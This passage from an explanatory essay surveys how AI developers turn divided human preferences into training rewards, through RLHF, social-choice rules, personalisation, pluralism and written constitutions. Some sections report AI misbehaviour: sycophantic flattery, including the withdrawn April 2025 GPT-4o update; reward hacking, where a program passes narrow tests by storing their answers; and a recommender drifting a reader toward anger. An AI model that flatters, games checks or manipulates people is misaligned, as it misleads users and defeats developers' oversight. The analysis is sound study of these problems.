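The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this, but not conclusively, because they inferred the causes from the answers. If one recipe is 53 words long and the other 356, different preferences about length are an obvious explanation for a split vote, but some annotators may have skimmed the long one. The researchers used labels that other people had already collected, so they couldn't ask anyone to judge a pair again.

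They also tested whether reward models give smaller gaps to divided pairs, as they should in principle, since a 60–40 split implies a gap of 0.41 and a 90–10 split implies one of about 2.2. The difference was modest. One reward model, trained to predict scores from 1 to 5, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they were divided. That model had learned from combined scores, but the researchers report that training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. A chatbot trained with such a reward model is rewarded nearly as much for taking sides on a matter of taste as for giving the answer everyone prefers.

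### A narrow menu

Annotators can express preferences only among the answers they are shown. If a canteen offered its diners only three pasta dishes, their votes would not show that 60 of them wanted curry. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in chatbot training.

Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Language models had generated the answers, and the researchers had selected three of the four to reflect different values. For example, if someone was struggling with a loss, one answer might draw on her faith and another might give secular advice about taking time to heal. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then put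 the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in that range.

Randomly sampling several answers from a model doesn't help much. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first. Annotators who would have chosen such an answer had to pick something else, and the dataset recorded that choice as their preference.

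The researchers got more varied answers by telling a single model to write four at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. When they trained models to favour a particular set of values, the models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely changed, while those trained on the more varied sets beat the original model in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Another language model chose the preferred answers and scored the results. It agreed with human labels at least about 80% of the time, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall difference between the two kinds of training.

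The researchers used this method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared the answers. An older dataset from Anthropic, with 169,352 comparisons, has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show which answers people disagreed about.

### When neither answer is more correct

If reward models learn people's tastes, they should be able to predict which of two competent poems people will prefer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. The researchers first removed texts with factual mistakes, bad grammar or other obvious failings, and pairs of very different lengths. Trained annotators then rated each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality.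 A pair went into the test if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On an established test that includes safety and factual errors, reward models reach 95%.

The researchers conclude that RLHF mainly teaches reward models to detect errors. This is plausible, but the evidence has some gaps. One of the four models was built for mathematics, so its failure with poetry is not surprising. Its English results are also almost identical in every genre to those of another, much larger model, which suggests a copying mistake. And the "correct" choice was the one agreed on by a few people who had spent eight hours learning the same scoring guide. A reward model that had learned the tastes of ordinary users might do badly on this test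 because those tastes can differ from the trained judges'.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose did better. The best got 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the three that the researchers tested averaged about 65%. Writing out reasons may help here, although it made people worse at agreeing with experts about jam. One possible explanation is that the experts in this case had a written guide to creative quality, and reasons put into words are more likely to match a written standard.

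### Flattery

People sometimes prefer the less accurate answer. If a user wrongly says that red lentils need soaking overnight, he may prefer a chatbot that agrees. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

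*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training can magnify this bias. The effect depends on how much more reward the agreeing answers get and how often the chatbot agreed with the user before training. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user about soaking scores 0.41 more than every answer that corrects him, and the tilt strength is 5. A chatbot that agreed 30% of the time before training will then agree 76% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 7% of the time. A chatbot that almost always gives the right answer before training is therefore partly protected, because training has few agreeing answers to favour.

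Training can make a model agree with users more often even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.2. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, a tilt strength of 1 lowers agreement to 38%, but a tilt strength of 5 raises it to 94%, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are the charming ones. A developer who checked only the averages, or trained gently at first, would expect agreement to fall.

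Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. It is less clear how strongly human preferences favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three datasets, including Community Alignment, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. Some of the largest differences came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so they are not evidence that people want flattery. Still, a small bias in a particular kind of conversation could become a large one under strong training.

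Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

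One of several changes OpenAI had made to GPT‑4o was to add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

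OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction. A thumbs-up mostly records that a user liked a response at that moment. Someone told that it would be brave to resign tomorrow may sincerely press the button, then regret resigning a month later. Asking more users at the time would not have revealed the problem, because their enthusiasm was part of it.

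### Answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can check a chatbot's answers automatically instead of asking people which they prefer. They can run a program against a set of tests, or pass a mathematical proof to software that checks each step. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 if its answer passes and 0 if it fails. Strong training is then an advantage. If a chatbot solves a problem 10% of the time, a tilt strength of 5 raises this to 94% in the ideal case, and annotators' preference for good news doesn't affect the result.

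Shapira and colleagues argue that if an automatic checker rewards bad answers, somebody has specified the check wrongly. But a reward model learned from people may reward flattery because it has fitted the data perfectly and those people preferred flattery. Improving the fit would then make the problem worse.

Checks can be wrong. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that only stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass every test, and training will favour it as strongly as a real solution. The developers can add more lists, and they will know what they are trying to test. But most requests to a chatbot have no such test. Software can check whether a recipe contains peanuts, and perhaps whether its quantities add up, but not whether it explains each step in enough detail for the cook who asked for it.

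Developers therefore combine different rewards. OpenAI says that it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights given to these rewards can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose a user is wrong about soaking lentils. Correcting him scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for how much he likes the answer, while agreeing with him scores 0 for accuracy and 0.8 for liking. With equal weights, the correction wins by 1.3 to 0.8. If liking counts three times as much as accuracy, agreement wins by 2.4 to 1.9. Developers can determine the accuracy scores from a cookbook and estimate the liking scores from a survey, but they still have to choose the weights.

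## Should an AI system average tastes, adapt to each person, or reason about values?

Developers make many choices on users' behalf, including how much weight to give to what users like and how much to accuracy. Researchers have proposed four broad ways to handle these choices. Developers could keep one chatbot for everyone but choose openly how to combine people's preferences. They could fit the chatbot to each user, or train it to show the range of views that people hold. Or they could ask people to agree on principles and train the chatbot to follow them.

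### One chatbot and an open choice of rule

Ordinary RLHF in effect ranks answers by the Borda rule, so copies of an unpopular answer can change which answer wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed this with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the first set of descriptions gave the romantic ones the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies, the descriptions about art scored highest, although the simulated annotators' tastes had not changed.

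Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are more similar to it than to any other answer in the set. Suppose the possible answers fill a square and annotators see the answers at three of its corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer gives the two versions a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the others only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. With this weighting, adding the copies barely changed the scores for food, art and romance.

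Procaccia and colleagues don't claim that copies often do this much damage in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights also depend on how developers measure similarity. Two lentil recipes that differ by a single "don't" may count as near-copies even though one gives the wrong advice about soaking.

Weighting can't recover how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility can be lost because this information is missing. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and that these utilities can be meaningfully averaged across users. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with d equal to β times the difference between her utilities for the two answers, so her choices follow her utilities more closely when β is higher. If β is 5, a user with utility 1 for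 an answer chooses it over an answer with utility 0 99% of the time, while a user with utility 0.1 for it does so 62% of the time. The first user cares ten times as much but is only about 1.6 times as likely to choose the answer.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 students who use the college-advice chatbot need to hear about the Pell Grant. They get a utility of 1 from the answer that mentions it and 0 from any other. The other 80 get 0 from that answer and 0.1 from any other. The first group chooses the grant answer in 99.3% of comparisons and the second in 37.8%, so it wins about half overall (0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%) and appears tied with the others. But its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many other answers and each student makes only one comparison, no rule can find the grant answer except by luck.

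Gölz and colleagues divide the best achievable average utility by the average that a method achieves, and call the worst-case ratio the method's distortion. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user belongs to Nash learning from human feedback, which dispenses with scores. Developers using it look for a mixture of answers that annotators would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other mixture. (The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, since the method treats training as a game between two chatbots.)

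| β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on the distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

These figures leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the chatbot's original behaviour. With the penalty, the guarantee for Nash learning still holds, but RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three recipes: a plain one, a rhyming one and an excellent one. Of 10,000 users, 9,998 get 0.1 from the plain recipe, nothing from the rhyming one and 1 from the excellent one. The other two users get 1 from the rhyming recipe and nothing from the rest. Against the excellent recipe, the plain one wins about 2.2 comparisons in 10,000, and the rhyming one wins about 2.5 because of the two users who like it. If nearly all the comparisons are against the excellent recipe, the reward model therefore scores the rhyming recipe above the plain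 one.

If the chatbot almost never wrote the excellent recipe before training, the penalty keeps it rare, and strong training produces rhymes. Average utility is then about 500 times lower than if the chatbot had stuck to the plain recipe. This result depends on annotators mostly judging a kind of answer the chatbot hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when annotators compare the chatbot's typical answers. Their results are proofs about worst cases, so they don't show how much utility existing chatbots lose.

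### Majorities and proportional shares

When one answer beats every other in a majority vote, Nash learning leads the chatbot to give that answer every time. With a 51–49 split, 49% of people can therefore never get the answer they prefer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a rule under which the chatbot gives each answer roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best.

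Comparisons between pairs set an upper limit on how many people like a dish best, though they don't directly reveal the number. Everyone whose favourite is curry prefers it to every other dish, so their share can't exceed curry's share of the vote in its worst contest. In the canteen's majority cycle, curry's worst result was 35 votes against lentils, so at most 35 diners can like curry best. The rule makes each dish's chance proportional to its limit. The table compares this rule with the other two, using the canteen's cycle and the 100 annotators who ranked answers A, B and C.

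| Rule | 60 rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A | The canteen's majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, trained strongly | Always B | Always curry |
| Nash learning | Always A | Curry 36%, lentils 34%, pasta 30% |
| Proportional rule | A 60%, B 40% | Curry 35%, pasta 33%, lentils 32% |

In both cases the proportional rule happens to match people's first choices exactly. Usually it can only approximate them.

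Kim and colleagues tested the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people preferred the recommended film to one picked at random. They also divided each film's share of recommendations by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio.

| Rule | Preferred to a random film | Proportionality for the worst-treated film |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
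| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0.49 |

No rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that beats all the others. If people split 60–40 between two dishes, guaranteeing each group a share requires sometimes serving the less popular dish, which a rule that always picks the winner would never do. Kim and colleagues added a setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other. When they trained a small language model on preferences about writing style, the proportional version scored 0.50 for proportionality, compared with 0.38 for a standard method. Annotators preferred the proportional version's answers to the original model's 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the standard method. A language model stood in for human annotators and also classified the answers, so these figures are less reliable than those for films.

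The proportional rule makes most sense for a shared choice that comes up repeatedly, such as the canteen's daily dish. It is a bad idea for questions of fact. If 40% of annotators wrongly think that red lentils need soaking, the chatbot would give the wrong advice 40% of the time, whereas following the majority would be right almost every time. The rule also matches private tastes less often than following the majority does. If 60% of users like brief recipes, a chatbot that is always brief suits 60% of them. A chatbot that is brief at random 60% of the time suits users only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it sometimes gives the other 40% what they like.

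Another option is to maximise average welfare but set a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, modelled the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Both RLHF and a system that maximised average welfare would have left some annotators worse off than random choices between answers. A minimum removes such losses by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

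Suppose a chatbot can answer in two ways. The first gives 90 people a gain of 1 each and 10 people a loss of 3 each, for a total gain of 60. The second gives all 100 people a gain of 0.2, for a total of 20. If each person must at least break even on average, the chatbot must answer in the second way about 94% of the time, and the total gain is 22.5. If each person may lose up to 1 on average, the total rises to 35. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found in their data that stricter minimums for each person lowered average welfare, and that protecting a few people accounted for most of the drop.

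One objection to choosing a rule openly is that it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that ordinary RLHF already decides how much each person counts, through the selection of annotators, and leaves some people worse off. A stated rule at least gives critics something specific to dispute. But Wojtowicz and colleagues don't say who should set the rule. Their method also requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and no formula for combining preferences provides that comparison.

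### A different chatbot for each user

If only one person will read a recipe, there is little reason to set its length by vote instead of by that person's taste. But few users will make enough comparisons to train their own reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that address this by learning a few reward components from all users, then estimating each user's weights on those components from a handful of choices.

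Suppose the components are brevity and explanation. A short recipe scores 3 for brevity and 0 for explanation, and a long one scores 0 and 3. If Carl's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, his reward is 2.1 for the short recipe and 0.9 for the long one. The formula that reward models use predicts that he will choose the short one 77% of the time. Ann's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the prediction for her is only 14%. A shared model with the average of their weights predicts 43% for both, which is far from either person's rate.

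How much developers gain from this depends on how well they can estimate the weights. In the experiments on jokes, people with similar tastes predicted someone's choices better than the whole group did only when there was enough data to identify who those similar people were. But people whose tastes run against the majority's have the most to gain from personal models, because the whole group predicted their choices worse than chance.

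Personal reward models suit style and flavour but not facts, because a user may prefer answers that say lentils need soaking whether or not they do. They also don't suit messages that affect other people. If a user asks for a cruel joke about his colleague Ann and enjoys it, his reward model will score such jokes higher without accounting for how Ann felt. Developers can respond by personalising only the tone and length of answers. That works for recipes, but length is harder to separate from content in medicine, where a shorter answer may leave out a side effect.

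Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that a personalised system will narrow what people read and confirm what they already think. Some researchers have called for limits on personalisation because of this risk.

A system could also change the preferences it serves. Suppose a news assistant's reward equals a reader's satisfaction. She is open-minded and rates varied articles 0.6 on average. She rates angry articles 0.4 at first, but after 20 days of them she comes to enjoy them and rates them 0.9 from then on. Over 100 days, the varied articles would produce a total reward of 60, while the angry ones would produce 80, with 8 from the first 20 days and 72 from the rest. Training for long-term satisfaction would favour the angry articles even if nobody intended to manipulate her, and her ratings would suggest that she was getting happier.

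*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers several ways to define what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want. All of them either allow some undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Banning every change in preferences would also rule out helping Carl to enjoy string quartets, which he may be glad of later. Judging a change by the preferences he has afterwards doesn't work either, because a successfully manipulated reader is also glad of the change. Someone has to judge which changes are good for people, and they can't do that from people's preferences alone.

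### Showing the range of views

Some questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, have no single answer that would satisfy everyone, and it would be odd for a chatbot to give each person the answer they already believe. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, defines three ways a model could reflect different views on such questions.

- An Overton pluralistic model describes the range of reasonable answers in one reply. (The Overton window is the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.)
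- A steerable pluralistic model can answer from a particular point of view on request, such as that of a Jain or a cattle farmer.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 20% of the population think eating meat is wrong, the model says so in about 20% of its replies.

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions before and after training on human preferences. After training, the answers were generally less similar to the spread of answers from real people. This fits the mathematics of RLHF, in which strong training exaggerates a majority preference.

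Researchers have since tried to preserve the spread of views. Some divide annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that needs no groups and instead looks for a small set of reward models whose votes split the way the annotators' votes do. If 60% of annotators prefer a brief recipe, three of five reward models should prefer it too. A developer could then show users several answers, combine them into one statement, pick the model closest to a user's stated view, or choose among the models at random. Community Alignment found that a single model can also produce a wider range of answers when asked.

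The main objection is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. They could present errors as reasonable views by including too many, or hide disagreement that the method is supposed to show by including too few. Developers can reply that they should settle factual questions on the evidence and show a range of views only where people disagree about values. That rule is sensible, but people also disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values.

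Describing several views helps citizens understand one another before they vote, but they still have to make the shared choice themselves. Matching a population's answers is useful for other purposes, such as predicting a survey. A person who asks a chatbot for advice would not want it to give wrong answers as often as the public does.

### Asking people for principles

Annotators can also say what they want from a chatbot in general. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. This replaces some of the annotators' comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to combine people's views to write the list, and someone has to use judgment when two principles conflict.

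In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for an AI model. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The researchers kept the rules that had support across the groups. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but it emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable.

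Keeping only widely supported rules avoids disputes but leaves the chatbot without guidance on the questions that divide people most. The researchers also made some of the decisions themselves, because they had to merge similar rules and reword them for training.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge answers to contested requests, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI treated their views as advice. It changed some passages but did not adopt every suggestion.

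The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, helps a group write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one.
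4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system drafts a revised version in the same way.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, who had less practice than professionals.

A statement everyone accepts may still be vague or false. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, which partly answers the concern about vagueness. But the machine is designed to produce agreement and doesn't check facts, so its statements may still be false. It therefore suits shared choices where people need a position most of them can accept, and is less useful for factual questions such as whether fish has gone off. When people don't need to agree,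 as when ordering lunch, it would be simpler to let them choose different dishes.

### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers rely too much on preferences, because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it and people sometimes face options they can't rank. Ann may regard a career as a chef and life in a religious community as too different to compare. A model that assigns each a number will still rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal.

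"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms. People already judge human professionals this way. They expect a pharmacist to fill prescriptions accurately, warn about dangerous combinations and keep confidences, not to add up the preferences of everyone in the shop or give customers whatever they would enjoy most. Customers with different religions and politics can accept these rules because each of them needs a pharmacist they can trust.

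The weak point of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is that a general chatbot has no settled role. The same system may act as a tutor, a friend and a legal adviser within an hour, and people disagree about what a good friend should say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people could negotiate norms for each use, and that agreeing on a tutor's duties is easier than agreeing on the good life. This seems right for the more familiar jobs, but there is less precedent for an artificial friend.

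*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls for "thick" models of value. These would separate the values people live by from passing wants, and would record how those values depend on relationships and institutions. Such a model would not treat a parent's choice of a quick dinner as evidence that she values speed above eating with her children. But its account of her values would be hard to check. The experiments on posters and switched photographs showed that people's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what they like, so a fluent explanation of someone's deepest values could also be wrong.

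### Would informed people agree?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these hypothetical wishes agreed. He didn't want its programmers to impose their own values, or the AI to simply satisfy people's current wishes.

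Yudkowsky's proposal resembles the advice of a fully informed self, but the AI has to apply the idea to all of humanity at once, and the results have to agree well enough for it to act on them. If Sobel was right that no adviser can properly understand every life one person might lead, the problem is harder for eight billion people. Yudkowsky answers the worry about disagreement by having the AI leave a matter alone if it finds no agreement. But doing nothing is also a choice, for example when a canteen has to serve something.

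In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because people with lasting disagreements develop conventions and institutions for living with one another. They deny that rational people would come to agree on values if they had enough information and time to talk. They want AI systems to learn what is appropriate in each setting, let communities set different rules, and keep adjusting as the rules change. They would also spread authority over the systems among many bodies.

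There isn't much direct evidence about what ideally informed people would want, because no one is ideally informed. Real discussion gives some support to both sides. In the weekend polls that List and colleagues studied, people's rankings came closer to a common order, but people became slightly more divided about which option was best. Disagreements like Dora's about the pasta sauce disappear when people learn the facts. But Frank already knows what his fried breakfasts will probably do to him, and he and his doctor may still disagree about whether they are worth it.

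Leibo and colleagues' position is harder to defend when a community's rules harm another community or some of its own members. If a community thinks that girls should eat last, a system that follows local standards will help enforce that rule. Leibo and colleagues can say that people outside the community may object, negotiate and apply pressure, as they do now. A realist will answer that the girls deserve an equal share whether or not anyone manages to apply that pressure. Deciding how to train a chatbot doesn't settle this old dispute about objective value.

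### What the developers' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats facts, contested values and personal preferences differently. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because of their values, such as the ethics of abortion, and should not volunteer its own opinion on them. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Users can change Claude's tone, for instance by asking for blunt criticism, but Claude should avoid flattery. The constitution also allows a user to rely on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is a modest version of the informed-preference test.

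OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, makes similar distinctions. The way a user phrases a question can affect the tone and style of the answer but should not affect its factual content. On contested subjects the model should describe the main views fairly, especially those with good evidence behind them. But it should not treat every moral question as open, and it can say plainly that some things, such as slavery, are wrong.

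Both documents therefore combine personalisation for style, a range of views for contested values, and fixed principles for the rest. They describe what the companies intend, and training may not achieve it. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would have to identify what kind of question it was being asked, and many questions are of more than one kind. If Frank asks a chatbot what his breakfasts are doing to his heart, it should give him the same estimate it would give anyone else with his medical history, in whatever tone he likes. If he asks whether the breakfasts are worth three years of his life, it can help him think about what those years might be like. If he then insists on a yes or no, the chatbot must either refuse or decide how much his pleasure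 should count against his health.
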